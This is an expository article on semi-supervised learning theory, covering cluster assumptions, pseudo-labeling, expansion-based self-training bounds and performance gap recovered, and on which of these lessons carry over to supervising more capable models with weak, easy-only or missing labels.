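# Which semi-supervised learning lessons transfer to supervising superhuman models

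## Two settings: learning from few trusted labels and learning from weak or missing ones

Semi-supervised learning trains a machine learning model on a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. A label is the answer the model should give for an input, such as "cat" for a photograph of a cat. Labeling takes human time, sometimes an expert's, as when a doctor has to read a scan. Unlabeled photographs and texts cost very little. For decades, researchers have looked for ways to use unlabeled data, and they now have theorems about when it helps, methods that do well on standard tests, and a fairly good record of how those methods fail.

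Supervising superhuman models is a newer problem that resembles this one. AI developers guide their models largely by human judgments of the models' output, and those judgments become unreliable once the output is too complicated for people to check. The supervisor then has labels that are partly wrong, or has none for the cases that matter most. Semi-supervised learning seems like a natural place to look for help. How much of it transfers depends on which of its assumptions still hold when the model is superhuman.

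### The classical setting

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes (airplanes, cats, trucks and so on), with 50,000 training images. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, kept the labels of only 40 images, four per class, and trained a neural network on those 40 together with the full set without labels. The network classified 88.61 percent of new images correctly, averaged over five different choices of the 40. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, trained the same type of network on 4,000 labeled images and no unlabeled ones, and it reached just under 80 percent. The training procedures differed, so the comparison is rough, but the unlabeled images clearly helped a lot.

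In *Self-Training*, Amini, Feofanov and colleagues give the learner $m$ labeled pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ from a distribution $P(x, y)$ and $u$ further inputs from the same distribution without their labels, where $m$ is much smaller than $u$. The learner must produce a classifier $h$ with a lower error rate, $R(h) = P(h(x) \neq y)$, than the labeled pairs alone would allow. This setup assumes that labeled and unlabeled inputs come from one distribution, that the list of classes stays the same, and that the labels are correct. Labels assumed correct are *trusted labels*, also called *seed labels* because the rest of the labeling grows from them.

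Grandvalet and Bengio show in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* that, by default, an unlabeled image does not help train a classifier. A standard way to train a classifier is to maximize the log-probability it assigns to the labels in the data. An unlabeled image could belong to any class, and the classifier's probabilities over all classes add up to 1, so the image adds $\log 1 = 0$ to the training objective whatever the classifier predicts. Any benefit has to come from an added assumption about how inputs relate to labels.

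Semi-supervised learning usually relies on the *cluster assumption*, which is that inputs form groups whose members mostly share a label. A closely related assumption is that the boundary between two classes lies where examples are sparse. For example, if photographs of cats form one group and photographs of trucks another, a model can use unlabeled images to find the groups, and a few labels are enough to identify which group is which.

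But the groups have to match the categories being learned. Grandvalet and Bengio also tested methods for recognizing seven expressions in 375 photographs of faces. A method that spreads labels between similar-looking photographs got 63.8 percent of them wrong, against 86 percent for random guessing and about 20 percent for people. It probably did poorly because the photographs grouped by person instead of by expression. The collection held several pictures of each person, so a photograph's closest neighbors would show the same person with a different expression. In *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, a survey of the theory, Mey and Loog (2019) warn that adding unlabeled data can lower performance when a method's assumptions fail.

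### Three ways to use unlabeled examples

*Pseudo-labeling* turns the model's own predictions into training targets. *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) treats the network's most probable class for each unlabeled example as the true label, recomputes these pseudo-labels at every update, and slowly raises their influence from zero. On handwritten digits with 100 trusted labels, this cut the error rate from 21.89 to 16.15 percent. *Self-training* is the broader name for training a model on its own pseudo-labels, often in rounds. The model first trains on the trusted labels, then pseudo-labels the unlabeled examples on which it is most confident, adds them to the training set, and trains again. The risk is *confirmation bias*, in which training on a wrong pseudo-label strengthens the model's error.

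*Entropy minimization* rewards confident predictions on unlabeled examples. The entropy of a prediction with class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k .$$

Grandvalet and Bengio penalize uncertain predictions by adding their average entropy on the unlabeled examples, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to the training loss. Entropy is 0.69 for a 50–50 prediction between two classes, about 0.06 for a 99–1 prediction, and 0 for a fully certain one. Examples near a class boundary get uncertain predictions, so training can reduce the penalty by moving the boundary to where there are few examples. A confidently wrong prediction lowers the penalty as much as a confidently right one. Lee argues that pseudo-labeling has the same effect, because training a network to predict the class it already rates most likely makes it more certain of that class.

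*Consistency regularization* penalizes a model when its predictions change under edits that should not change the label. For images, the edits may be flips and small shifts. If $\alpha(u)$ and $\alpha'(u)$ are two randomly edited copies of an unlabeled image $u$, a simple form of the penalty is

$$\sum_{u} \left\lVert p(y \mid \alpha(u)) - p(y \mid \alpha'(u)) \right\rVert^2 .$$

An early variant, Laine and Aila's *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2016), trains the network to match a consensus of its own predictions from different passes through the data, with the inputs edited differently each time. Choosing the edits brings in human knowledge without any labels, since a person has decided that a cat moved slightly to the left is still a cat.

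FixMatch combines pseudo-labeling with consistency. The network first predicts the class of a lightly edited image. If its top probability is at least 0.95, that class becomes a pseudo-label, and the network is trained to predict it for a heavily distorted copy of the image. Both parts matter. In a test with 250 labels, Sohn and colleagues replaced the heavy distortions with light ones, and accuracy peaked at 45 percent and then collapsed to 12 percent.

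### What the benchmarks supply

Researchers usually build a semi-supervised benchmark by taking a fully labeled dataset and hiding most of the labels. Oliver and colleagues point out that this guarantees, among other things, that all the unlabeled images belong to the labeled classes, which may not be true in a real application. For example, someone who wants to recognize ten particular people might download a large collection of random faces that includes almost none of the ten.

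Known class proportions are another. Sohn and colleagues used four labeled images per class from a dataset with equally large classes, and Lee also used an equal number of labeled digits from each class. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, FixMatch with 400 labels got about 49 percent of images wrong. Using the class proportions, by adding a term that pushes the overall mix of predictions toward the class mix of the labeled set, reduced this to 40 percent.

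Developers also use a *validation set*, a group of examples with trusted labels, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Lee kept 1,000 labeled digits for this purpose even in the experiment that trained on only 100. For SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, Oliver and colleagues describe a standard validation set of roughly 7,000 images alongside a training set of 1,000 labeled images. These extra labels can keep a false assumption from harming a method. Grandvalet and Bengio constructed an artificial problem with two clusters in which the true class boundary cut each cluster down the middle. They tuned $\lambda$ using held-back labeled examples, which set it close to zero and left the unlabeled data with almost no influence. A competing method that modeled the two clusters directly had no such setting, and its error rose steadily as the number of unlabeled examples grew.

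Even correctly labeled examples can be poor ones to learn from. With one labeled image per class on CIFAR-10, FixMatch reached a median accuracy of 78 percent when Sohn and colleagues chose the most typical images, but only 10 percent, the same as guessing, when they chose outliers. They ranked the images by typicality using models trained on all the labels, so someone with few labels could not have chosen images this way.

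### Supervising a model more capable than its supervisor

The common method for steering language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback, strengthens the behavior that human raters score highly. It works when raters can tell good output from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) illustrates what changes with superhuman models through the example of an AI assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which a person must then judge safe or unsafe to run. When raters cannot tell good output from bad, they produce *weak labels*, which are labels from a supervisor less capable than the model that learns from them.

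Unlike a small set of trusted labels, weak labels often contain errors that follow a pattern. Raters fail on hard cases or approve answers that merely sound right, and a capable model can learn such a pattern. From the same labels, the model could learn to give the correct answer, but it could also learn to give the answer the supervisor would give. Training rewards the second more reliably because the supervisor's answers are the targets. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited training data, simply fitting weak labels should reproduce the supervisor, including its errors.

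The reason to hope otherwise is *pretraining*. The FixMatch network started with random weights and had to learn from the CIFAR images what distinguishes a cat from a truck. By the time a supervisor works with a language model, its developers have already trained it to predict text across an enormous collection of writing, and in the process it has formed internal representations of many distinctions that nobody labeled. The supervisor only *finetunes* it, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of examples for one task. Burns and colleagues reason that if a model can write complicated code, it should also have some representation of whether the code follows the user's instructions. The supervisor would then not have to teach the task, only to *elicit* it, which means getting the model to use what it learned in pretraining.

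In the classical setting, the learner finds groups in the data and uses the labels to name them. In elicitation, a pretrained model already represents many concepts, and the labels have to identify which one is the *target concept*, such as true versus false. How well this can work depends on whether the model represents the target concept at all and on the concept's *salience*, meaning how readily the model's representations or predictions separate examples by that concept.

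### Three label regimes

In the **weak-label regime**, every training example has a label, but some labels are wrong. Burns and colleagues study this regime using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They finetune the small model on true labels for half of a dataset, have it predict labels for the other half, and finetune a larger model, the *student*, on those predictions. In their experiments with this procedure, called *weak-to-strong training*, the student usually outperformed its supervisor. The supervisor's labels cover the whole task, so the student trains on hard examples as well as easy ones, but nothing indicates which labels are wrong.

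In the **easy-label regime**, the supervisor labels only what people can judge reliably and hopes for *easy-to-hard generalization*, meaning that the skill extends to harder examples. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, which are rated for difficulty by how human players fare on them. They trained models on puzzles rated below a cutoff, as low as 800 in one case, and tested them on puzzles rated 2000 or more. The easy and hard examples can also come from different tasks. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and hoped the model would correctly judge solutions to mathematical word problems.

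This regime looks the most like the classical setting of the three, since it has trusted labels and can add unlabeled hard examples. Unlike in the classical setting, however, the trusted labels cover only easy examples, and the model has to perform on hard ones. The questions "Is this statement true?" and "Would a person believe this statement?" have nearly the same answers on easy examples, so easy labels do little to distinguish them.

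In the **no-label regime**, the supervisor has unlabeled examples of the task, a pretrained model and perhaps a written question to put to it. *Unsupervised elicitation* tries to get good answers from these alone. Its methods search for a labeling that meets some internal requirement, such as giving a statement and its negation opposite answers. Canavan and colleagues compare methods without letting them use the proportion of true statements in the training set, the presence of other prominent features, or the fact that some questions have no objective answer. These restrictions are realistic. For example, someone who collects programs to find malicious ones will have mostly harmless programs, but will not know what proportion are harmless.

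A method of this kind may also split the statements correctly into two groups without identifying which group is true. Canavan and colleagues settled this for their fully unsupervised methods by choosing the orientation that scored better at ranking true statements above false ones. Computing that score requires true labels, so this step reintroduces a small amount of supervision. A method may also split the statements by some other feature, if that feature is more salient to the model than their truth.

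### Performance gap recovered

Weak-to-strong experiments need a measure of how much of the student's ability the weak labels brought out. Accuracy alone does not give one, because it mixes the effect of the training with the strength of the two models. Burns and colleagues therefore define the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student trained on weak labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{student trained on true labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

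Each term is a score on the same test. In one of their experiments the weak supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, which identified 56.6 percent of test images correctly. The student was a simple classifier on top of DINO, a stronger vision network whose pretraining used no labels. With AlexNet's labels the student reached 64.2 percent, and with true labels 74.9 percent. So

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{64.2 - 56.6}{74.9 - 56.6} = \frac{7.6}{18.3} \approx 0.415,$$

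or 41.5 percent of the gap. A PGR of 1 means that weak labels did as well as true ones, and 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor. The value turns negative if the student does worse.

A model can have a higher PGR than another and still be less accurate. A second DINO network scored 60.7 percent with AlexNet's labels and 63.7 percent with true ones, which gives it a PGR of 57.8 percent even though it made more mistakes than the first. Computing a PGR also requires true labels, both to train the comparison student and to score the test. Experimenters have these labels because they choose tasks with known answers, but a supervisor doesn't have them for a task that no person can judge.

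### The assumptions, regime by regime

The table compares six assumptions of the classical setting with the three regimes. The entries describe what the person training the model can rely on, so they leave out the true labels that experimenters hold back for scoring. Two of the entries for weak labels follow Burns and colleagues' practice on their language tasks. The researchers used held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training, and they recommend estimating unequal class proportions from the weak supervisor's predictions.

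| Assumption | Weak labels on every example | Trusted labels on easy examples only | No labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct seed labels | No. Some labels are wrong, often in a pattern, and nothing marks which | Yes for easy examples, none for hard ones | None |
| Known task | Conveyed by labels that mix the task with the supervisor's errors | Conveyed by easy examples, on which different concepts may agree | Conveyed only by the wording of a question or by the method's internal requirements |
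| Clusters that match the task | Unknown. Weak labels allow an imperfect check | Open to checking on easy examples, unknown on hard ones | Unknown, with no labels to check against |
| One distribution | Holds in the standard experiments. In real use it requires a supervisor who can label the whole range of the task | Fails by design: labeled examples are easier than the target examples | No labeled set to match. Unlabeled examples can come from the target task itself |
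| Known class proportions | Estimated from weak labels, with their errors | Known for easy examples, unknown for hard ones | Unknown |
| Trusted validation set | No. Only held-out weak labels | For easy examples only | None |

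## What the classical guarantees promise, and what trusted labels contribute to them

The classical theorems quantify how many trusted labels a learner needs to name the groups it has found in unlabeled data. The simplest case is a 1995 result by Castelli and Cover, which Mey and Loog describe in their survey. Each of two classes has its own distribution of inputs, and the learner has enough unlabeled examples to work out both distributions exactly. It then needs trusted labels only to determine which distribution belongs to which class, and the classifier's excess error (its error above the lowest achievable) shrinks exponentially with the number of labels. Without such assumptions, the standard rate is $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ labels, so halving the excess error takes four times as many labels.

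Dan, Leqi and colleagues (2018), in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning*, extend this to $K$ classes, where the learner must match $K$ groups to $K$ names. If the classes are equally common and do not overlap, the learner can draw labeled examples at random until it has one from every group. This takes on the order of $K \log K$ labels, or about 29 on average for ten classes. They prove that a similar number is enough when the groups only roughly fit the classes, as long as the correct label is clearly the most common one in each group.

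Both results assume one group per class. A capable pretrained model may represent many more groups than the supervisor has classes, and then several classifications can fit the groups equally well.

### Four clusters, six labelings

Suppose a model represents political statements in four equally large, well-separated clusters: true and left-leaning, false and left-leaning, true and right-leaning, false and right-leaning. The supervisor wants to classify statements as true or false and knows that half of them are true. Under the cluster assumption, all members of a cluster get the same label. Two names can go on four clusters in $2^4 = 16$ ways, and in $\binom{4}{2} = 6$ of these each name covers half the statements. The six labelings come from three ways to divide the statements, each with two ways to assign the names:

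- true against false
- left against right
- a mixed division, with true left-leaning and false right-leaning statements on one side and the remaining two clusters on the other

All six labelings respect the clusters perfectly, so more unlabeled statements will not help to choose between them. Mey and Loog describe a general result of this kind by Seeger. If the process that generates the inputs is independent of the rule that assigns the labels, unlabeled examples should not change anyone's beliefs about the rule. The cluster assumption avoids this by linking the two, which here rules out every labeling that splits a cluster. But the distribution of the statements is independent of which of the six remaining labelings the supervisor has in mind.

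One trusted label reduces the six possibilities to three, because it fixes the name of one cluster. Suppose the first labeled statement is true and left-leaning. If the second is true and right-leaning, only true/false remains, since these two clusters already fill the half named "true". A false left-leaning statement would rule out only left/right, and a false right-leaning one would rule out only the mixed division. Labels from three different clusters are always enough to identify the true/false division. If the supervisor labels statements at random, identifying it takes 3.7 labels on average. A supervisor who did not know the proportion of true statements would need a label from every cluster, which takes 8.3 on average.

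The labels' coverage therefore matters more than their number. Suppose a supervisor has a thousand trusted labels, but every statement labeled true is left-leaning and every statement labeled false is right-leaning. Sorting the statements by political leaning then fits all thousand labels as well as sorting them by truth.

The ambiguity also grows quickly with the number of features the model represents. Three yes/no features give eight clusters and 70 balanced labelings, and four features give sixteen clusters and 12,870. With four features, the supervisor needs labels from fifteen of the sixteen clusters in the worst case. If the supervisor could assume that the target concept is one of the four features, and not some combination of them, only eight labelings would be left and three well-chosen labels would be enough. But unlabeled data cannot confirm this assumption about how the model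 represents the concept.

### When a student improves on its teacher

Trusted labels can also work indirectly, by training a first classifier, the *teacher*, which then pseudo-labels the remaining data. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) proves that a student trained on these pseudo-labels can be more accurate than the teacher. The theorem applies to deep networks, whereas earlier analyses mostly covered linear models.

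The theorem uses a notion of neighboring inputs. For an input $x$, let $\mathcal{B}(x)$ contain every point within a small distance of some edited copy of $x$, such as a shifted photograph. Two inputs are neighbors if these sets overlap, and the neighborhood $\mathcal{N}(V)$ of a set $V$ contains all neighbors of its members. *Expansion* requires small sets to have larger neighborhoods. Let $P_i$ be the distribution of inputs in class $i$. It satisfies $(a, c)$-expansion if every set $V$ with $P_i(V) \le a$ has

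$$P_i(\mathcal{N}(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\, 1\}.$$

With $c = 6$, for example, any set that makes up 5 percent of a class has a neighborhood that makes up at least 30 percent of that class.

Neighbors must also nearly always share a class. Let $\mu$ be an upper bound on the proportion of inputs $x$ whose true class changes somewhere within $\mathcal{B}(x)$. For photographs of animals and small shifts, $\mu$ may be tiny. For code, it depends heavily on which edits $\mathcal{B}(x)$ allows, because changing one character can turn a safe program into an unsafe one.

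The student $G$ has to agree with the teacher and also give consistent predictions. Write $D(G)$ for the proportion of inputs on which student and teacher disagree, and $R_{\mathcal{B}}(G)$ for the proportion on which the student's prediction changes somewhere within $\mathcal{B}(x)$. The student minimizes

$$\frac{c+1}{c-1}\, D(G) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\, R_{\mathcal{B}}(G).$$

The theorem has two conditions besides the limit $\mu$. Let $\bar a$ be the teacher's error rate in its worst class. This must be below 1/3, and every class must satisfy $(\bar a, \bar c)$-expansion for some $\bar c$ above 3. The constant $c$ is the smaller of $\bar c$ and $1/\bar a$. Then

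$$\text{student error} \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{teacher error} + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu .$$

If a teacher mislabels 10 percent of each class and the expansion factor is 6, then $1/\bar a = 10$ and the smaller of the two numbers is 6. The student's error is therefore at most $\frac{2}{5} \times 10 = 4$ percent, plus $2.4\mu$. These numbers are attainable in principle, since Wei and colleagues show that classes shaped like Gaussian clouds can have an expansion factor of 6 for sets of up to 16 percent of a class. But the guarantee is sensitive to $\mu$. If 2.5 percent of inputs have neighbors across a class boundary, the bound rises to 10 percent, which equals the teacher's error rate and so no longer guarantees any improvement.

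The proof is a counting argument, which is easiest to follow for $\mu = 0$ and a perfectly consistent student. Let $V$ be the set of examples that student and teacher both get wrong. Because the student is consistent, it must also be wrong on all neighbors of $V$ in the same class. By expansion, these neighbors make up at least six times as much of the data as $V$ does. Suppose $V$ were 3 percent of the data. The student would then be wrong on at least 18 percent, and the teacher is wrong on only 10 percent, so the student would disagree with a correct teacher on at least 8 percent. Copying the teacher's errors would avoid disagreement on 3 percent of the data but add it on at least 8 percent, so predicting the true labels would have given a lower loss. The disagreement avoided equals the minimum added when $V$ is 2 percent of the data, so a student that minimizes the loss can share at most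 that many errors with its teacher. A similar count allows at most another 2 percent where only the student is wrong.

The bound also depends on how the teacher's errors are spread across the classes. Suppose the teacher mislabels 20 percent of one of two equally common classes and none of the other. Its overall error is still 10 percent, but $c$ falls to 5 and the bound rises to 5 percent plus $2.5\mu$. If the same 10 percent overall error falls entirely in one of four equally common classes, the teacher mislabels 40 percent of that class, and the theorem does not apply.

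Expansion concerns the whole distribution of possible inputs, which nobody can observe directly, and training images are too far apart to count as neighbors. To see whether the condition is realistic, Wei and colleagues used BigGAN, a model that can generate any number of images. For typical misclassified images, they found that BigGAN could generate correctly classified neighbors much closer than the nearest of 100,000 training images. This is encouraging for photographs, but it does not establish expansion for statements or programs, where it is less clear which edits should count as harmless.

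### Recovering classes without any names

Wei and colleagues also prove a theorem for a learner that has neither labels nor pseudo-labels. The learner picks the most consistent classifier among those that use every class often enough. Here the expansion condition has to hold for sets of up to half a class, though any factor $c$ above 1 will do. If the smallest class is also not too rare compared with $\mu$, the error is at most

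$$\max\left\{\frac{c}{c-1},\, 2\right\}\mu .$$

This looks stronger than the bound for pseudo-labels, since there is no teacher error in it. But the error in this theorem is

$$\min_{\pi}\; P\big(\pi(G(x)) \neq G^\star(x)\big),$$

where $G^\star$ gives the true class and $\pi$ ranges over all ways to rename the classes. A true/false classifier that is wrong about every statement has an error of zero by this measure, because swapping the two names makes it perfect. With ten classes there are 3,628,800 ways to assign the names. The same limit appears in other models of grouped data. *Learning Mixtures of Exponential Family* (2026) gives conditions for assigning every example to the correct group, again only up to a permutation of the groups.

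In the four-cluster example, the learner would not get even this far. The class of true statements consists of two separate clusters, each containing half of the class and having no neighbors outside itself, so the expansion condition fails. It has to fail, because the true/false, left/right and mixed divisions are all perfectly consistent, and no theorem could single out one of them. If the learner looked for four classes instead of two, the condition would hold and it would find the four clusters, but it could name them in any of 24 ways and still would not know which two to call true.

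### Two teachers with the same accuracy

Weak labels can provide the missing names if they are right often enough in each cluster. Two teachers could each label 75 percent of the statements correctly but make different errors. One might make its errors at random, mislabeling a quarter of every cluster. The other might label three clusters perfectly and call every false left-leaning statement true.

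Suppose that the allowed edits connect each cluster so thoroughly that a consistent student must give all its members the same label. The student then minimizes its loss by taking a majority vote of the teacher's labels in each cluster. When the teacher's errors are random, this vote is wrong 3.4 percent of the time in a cluster of 11 statements and less than once in 100,000 times in a cluster of 101, so the student ends up with almost perfect accuracy. With the other teacher, the vote among false left-leaning statements is unanimous and wrong. The student can agree with all the teacher's labels and be perfectly consistent while getting a quarter of the statements wrong.

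The main theorem of Wei and colleagues does not cover either teacher. The random errors affect 25 percent of each class, below the theorem's limit of one third, but expansion is too weak. Half a cluster is a quarter of its class, and its neighborhood can grow only to the whole cluster. That is growth by a factor of 2, and the theorem requires more than 3. A more general version in their appendix covers the random errors. It requires every sizable set of the teacher's errors to be outnumbered by its correctly pseudo-labeled neighbors of the same class. The random errors meet this condition because each cluster has three correct labels for every wrong one, but the errors in the filled cluster do not, because they have no correctly labeled neighbors.

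A majority vote can also make things worse. If a teacher mislabels 60 percent of a cluster that holds a quarter of the data, and nothing else, it is 85 percent accurate. The vote then turns the whole cluster wrong and leaves the student at 75 percent. Even a teacher with high overall accuracy can leave the student with a whole cluster wrong. If the data had twenty equal clusters, a teacher could be 95 percent accurate and still mislabel all of one, and the student would reproduce the error in full.

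Known class proportions would show the supervisor that something is wrong, because the teacher calls 75 percent of the statements true when the real figure is 50 percent, but they would not identify the filled cluster. A balanced labeling has to change one of the three clusters that the teacher calls true to false. Depending on which cluster changes, the result is the true/false, left/right or mixed division. Each disagrees with the teacher on exactly one cluster, so the weak labels give no reason to prefer the correct one. One trusted label on a false left-leaning statement would identify the correct division, whereas a label on a true statement would leave two options.

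Human supervisors are more likely to resemble the second teacher. If they cannot recognize a certain type of flaw in code, collecting more of their labels will not help. They need a few trusted labels from the category that people find hard to judge.

### Repeating the process

Self-training often runs for many rounds, with each student becoming the next teacher. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) analyzes this for linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features. Only the first model learns from real labels, which are noisy. In each later round, the previous model pseudo-labels a fresh set of inputs, and a new model fits those pseudo-labels exactly with the smallest possible weights.

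If there are at least as many examples as features, the new model is identical to the old one and nothing changes. With more features than examples, the new inputs cover only some of the possible directions in feature space, and the new model loses whatever the old one had learned in the others. Some of the loss is noise from the original labels, and some of it is signal. Wu and colleagues work out an example in which the inputs vary more along one direction than along all others, and the true weights point in that direction. Let $s$ be the variance of the inputs along it (the variance in every other direction is 1), $r$ the length of the true weight vector, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the label noise, and $\tau$ the ratio of features to examples minus 1. In the limit of many features and examples, each fit keeps a share $k = s/(s+\tau)$ of the signal, and the prediction error after $t$ rounds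 is $B_t + V_t$, with

$$B_t = s\,r^2\,(1 - k^{t+1})^2, \qquad V_t = \frac{1}{1+\tau}\,V_{t-1} + \frac{\tau r^2}{s}\,k^{2t+2},$$

starting from $V_0 = \sigma^2/\tau + \tau r^2 k^2/s$. The term $B_t$ measures forgotten signal and grows with every round, while $V_t$ measures noise and eventually vanishes. The table gives rounded values for $s = 25$, $r = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 4$ and twice as many features as examples.

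| Rounds of self-training | Forgotten signal | Noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 | 3.11 |
| 20 | 7.87 | 0.02 | 7.89 |

Three rounds of self-training cut the error by almost three quarters. From the thirteenth round on, the model is worse than before self-training, and its error approaches 25, the error from predicting zero for every input. Wu and colleagues also found a U-shaped error curve with a deep network on CIFAR-10 at moderate label noise. With more noise, the improvement lasted for more rounds.

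The model loses a signal faster when the inputs vary less along that signal's direction. Suppose the first labels mix a political signal, along a direction with variance 25, and a truth signal, along a direction with variance 2. By the formula for several directions, the first model keeps 96 percent of the political signal and 67 percent of the truth signal. After three rounds of self-training, the figures are 85 and 20 percent. Self-training in this model favors whichever signal varies more in the inputs, whether or not it is the target concept. The model is only linear, but it gives a concrete reason to worry about repeated self-training when the target concept is less prominent than a competing one.

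Wu and colleagues also give a method for choosing when to stop. It estimates each round's error from the original noisy labels, so it needs no separate validation set. However, the theory assumes that the label noise averages to zero and is unrelated to the input. If supervisors systematically overrate persuasive answers, the method cannot distinguish their bias from the signal and will choose the round that best preserves both. A small trusted set can help more here if it is used throughout training. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) trains a classifier together with a function that corrects labels, and uses a small clean dataset to guide the corrections so that errors do not accumulate.

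### How good the first classifier has to be

*The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers* (Takahashi, 2026) studies repeated self-training on data drawn from two Gaussian clouds, one per class. A linear classifier learns first from labeled examples, then from a new batch of pseudo-labeled examples in each round. Takahashi derives the results with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and checks them against simulations.

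The best way to self-train turns out to depend on the number of rounds. With few rounds, it helps to keep only confident pseudo-labels and to make large updates. With many rounds, the best results come from many tiny updates on *soft* pseudo-labels, which record the classifier's degree of confidence instead of a definite class. Tiny updates pick up the direction that separates the clouds while adding almost no noise. Let $M$ be the squared cosine of the angle between the classifier's direction and the ideal one, so that 0 means useless and 1 means perfect. For tiny updates,

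$$\frac{dM}{dt} = C\,M\,(1 - M),$$

where $C$ is positive under mild assumptions. Any starting value above 0 grows toward 1. For a squared loss Takahashi solves the equation exactly, and a classifier that starts at $M = 0.01$ reaches 0.6 after five units of the solution's natural time scale. A classifier that starts at exactly 0 stays there.

So the trusted labels only have to make the first classifier slightly better than chance. $M$ is a square, so it is the same for a classifier and its exact opposite. In the exact solution, the classifier's correlation with the ideal direction never changes sign. A first classifier slightly worse than chance would therefore become almost perfectly wrong, which is the problem of swapped names again.

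Self-training has further difficulty when the classes are unequal in size. A linear classifier has weights, which set the direction of the boundary, and a bias term, which shifts it. Over many rounds the weights shrink but the bias does not, and eventually the classifier would put every example in the same class. Takahashi freezes the bias at the value learned from the labeled examples and makes the pseudo-labels gradually more definite. With both changes, self-training came close to supervised training on true labels even when one class made up only 20 percent of the data. Without them, a gap remained even at a split of 49.5 to 50.5. A few trusted labels thus supplied a rough direction and a usable bias, and the unlabeled examples provided most of the remaining improvement.

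This works because the data contain only two clouds, one for each class. In the four-cluster example, a first classifier could be slightly informative about both truth and politics, and Takahashi's result does not determine which one self-training would strengthen.

### Which premises require trusted labels

A method can do without the cluster assumption, but only by relying more on the labels. Hirose, Irobe and Kanamori (2026), in *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite*, build on a method that uses unlabeled examples only to estimate a classifier's error more precisely. For example, to estimate the loss on false statements, the method first computes the average loss on all unlabeled statements as if they were all false. It then subtracts the part that comes from true statements, which it estimates from labeled true statements and the proportion of all statements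 that are true. The result is correct on average however the inputs are arranged, but only if that proportion is known and the labeled true statements are representative of all true statements. If the labeled ones are all easy, the method subtracts the wrong amount.

The table separates what each result needs from labels and from the data.

| Result | Needed from labels | Needed from the data |
|---|---|---|
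| Naming groups that are already known | Enough correct labels to identify every group | Groups that match the classes |
| Student trained on pseudo-labels | A teacher that is wrong on less than a third of every class | Expansion by a factor above 3 for sets up to the teacher's worst class error, and few neighbors across classes |
| Learning with no labels | Nothing to find the classes, but some labels to name them | Expansion for sets of up to half a class, and few neighbors across classes |
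| Repeated self-training, linear regression | First-round labels whose errors average to zero | A target signal along a direction in which the inputs vary strongly |
| Repeated self-training, two clouds | A first classifier better than chance and, for unequal classes, a good bias term | Two clouds that match the classes, and large enough unlabeled batches |
| Estimating error without a cluster assumption | Correct, representative labels and known class proportions | No cluster structure |

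The teacher in the second row could be a weak supervisor instead of a model trained on trusted labels, because the theorem only requires the teacher's errors to be rare enough in every class. Checking this requires trusted labels, however.

The same is true of most conditions in the right-hand column. Expansion and separation are properties of the data, but they depend on the true classes. In the four-cluster example, unlabeled statements are enough to show that there are four clusters, but not whether statements in the same cluster share a label under the target concept. Mey and Loog discuss one method, by Azizyan and colleagues, that uses labels to test such an assumption. It has a setting for how strongly to rely on the structure of the unlabeled data, and at zero it ignores that structure. The learner chooses the setting by its error on $n$ held-out labeled examples, which adds only a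 term of order $(\ln n)/n$ to the error bound. This protects against a false assumption when people can judge the task, but it requires held-out labels from the same distribution as the target task. A supervisor with trusted labels only for easy examples does not have them.

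## Theorems about students that learn from weak teachers

The theorem of Wei and colleagues requires the teacher's errors to stay below a third of each class, with every missing label counted as an error. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) prove bounds that also hold when the teacher labels very few examples.

The teacher in their main example classifies film reviews by two words. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student can improve on this teacher in two ways. *Pseudolabel correction* means the student is more accurate than the teacher on the reviews the teacher labeled. *Coverage expansion* means the student also does well on the reviews the teacher left unlabeled.

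Neither is guaranteed. A student that only counts words can fit this teacher perfectly by giving "incredible" a positive weight, "horrible" a negative one and every other word zero. It repeats all the teacher's errors and cannot classify reviews that contain neither word. The bounds therefore depend on what the student can fit, as well as on the data.

### Mistakes that are costly to copy

For each class $i$, let $S_i$ be the examples the teacher labels and $T_i$ the ones it leaves unlabeled. The teacher mislabels a share $\alpha_i$ of $S_i$, where $\alpha_i$ must be below one half. The student disagrees with the teacher on a share $D_i$ of $S_i$. A review's neighbors are its paraphrases. The student is robust at an input if it gives all the input's neighbors the same label, and $\rho_i$ is the share of $S_i$ where the student is not robust.

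The expansion condition links correctly labeled examples to mislabeled ones. Take the correctly labeled examples in $S_i$ on which the student is both right and robust. If they make up a share $v$ of all correctly labeled examples, and $v$ is above some threshold $q$, then their neighbors must make up more than $c\,v$ of the mislabeled examples. Under this condition,

$$\text{student error on } S_i \;\le\; D_i + \alpha_i\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha_i}{1-2\alpha_i}\,\rho_i .$$

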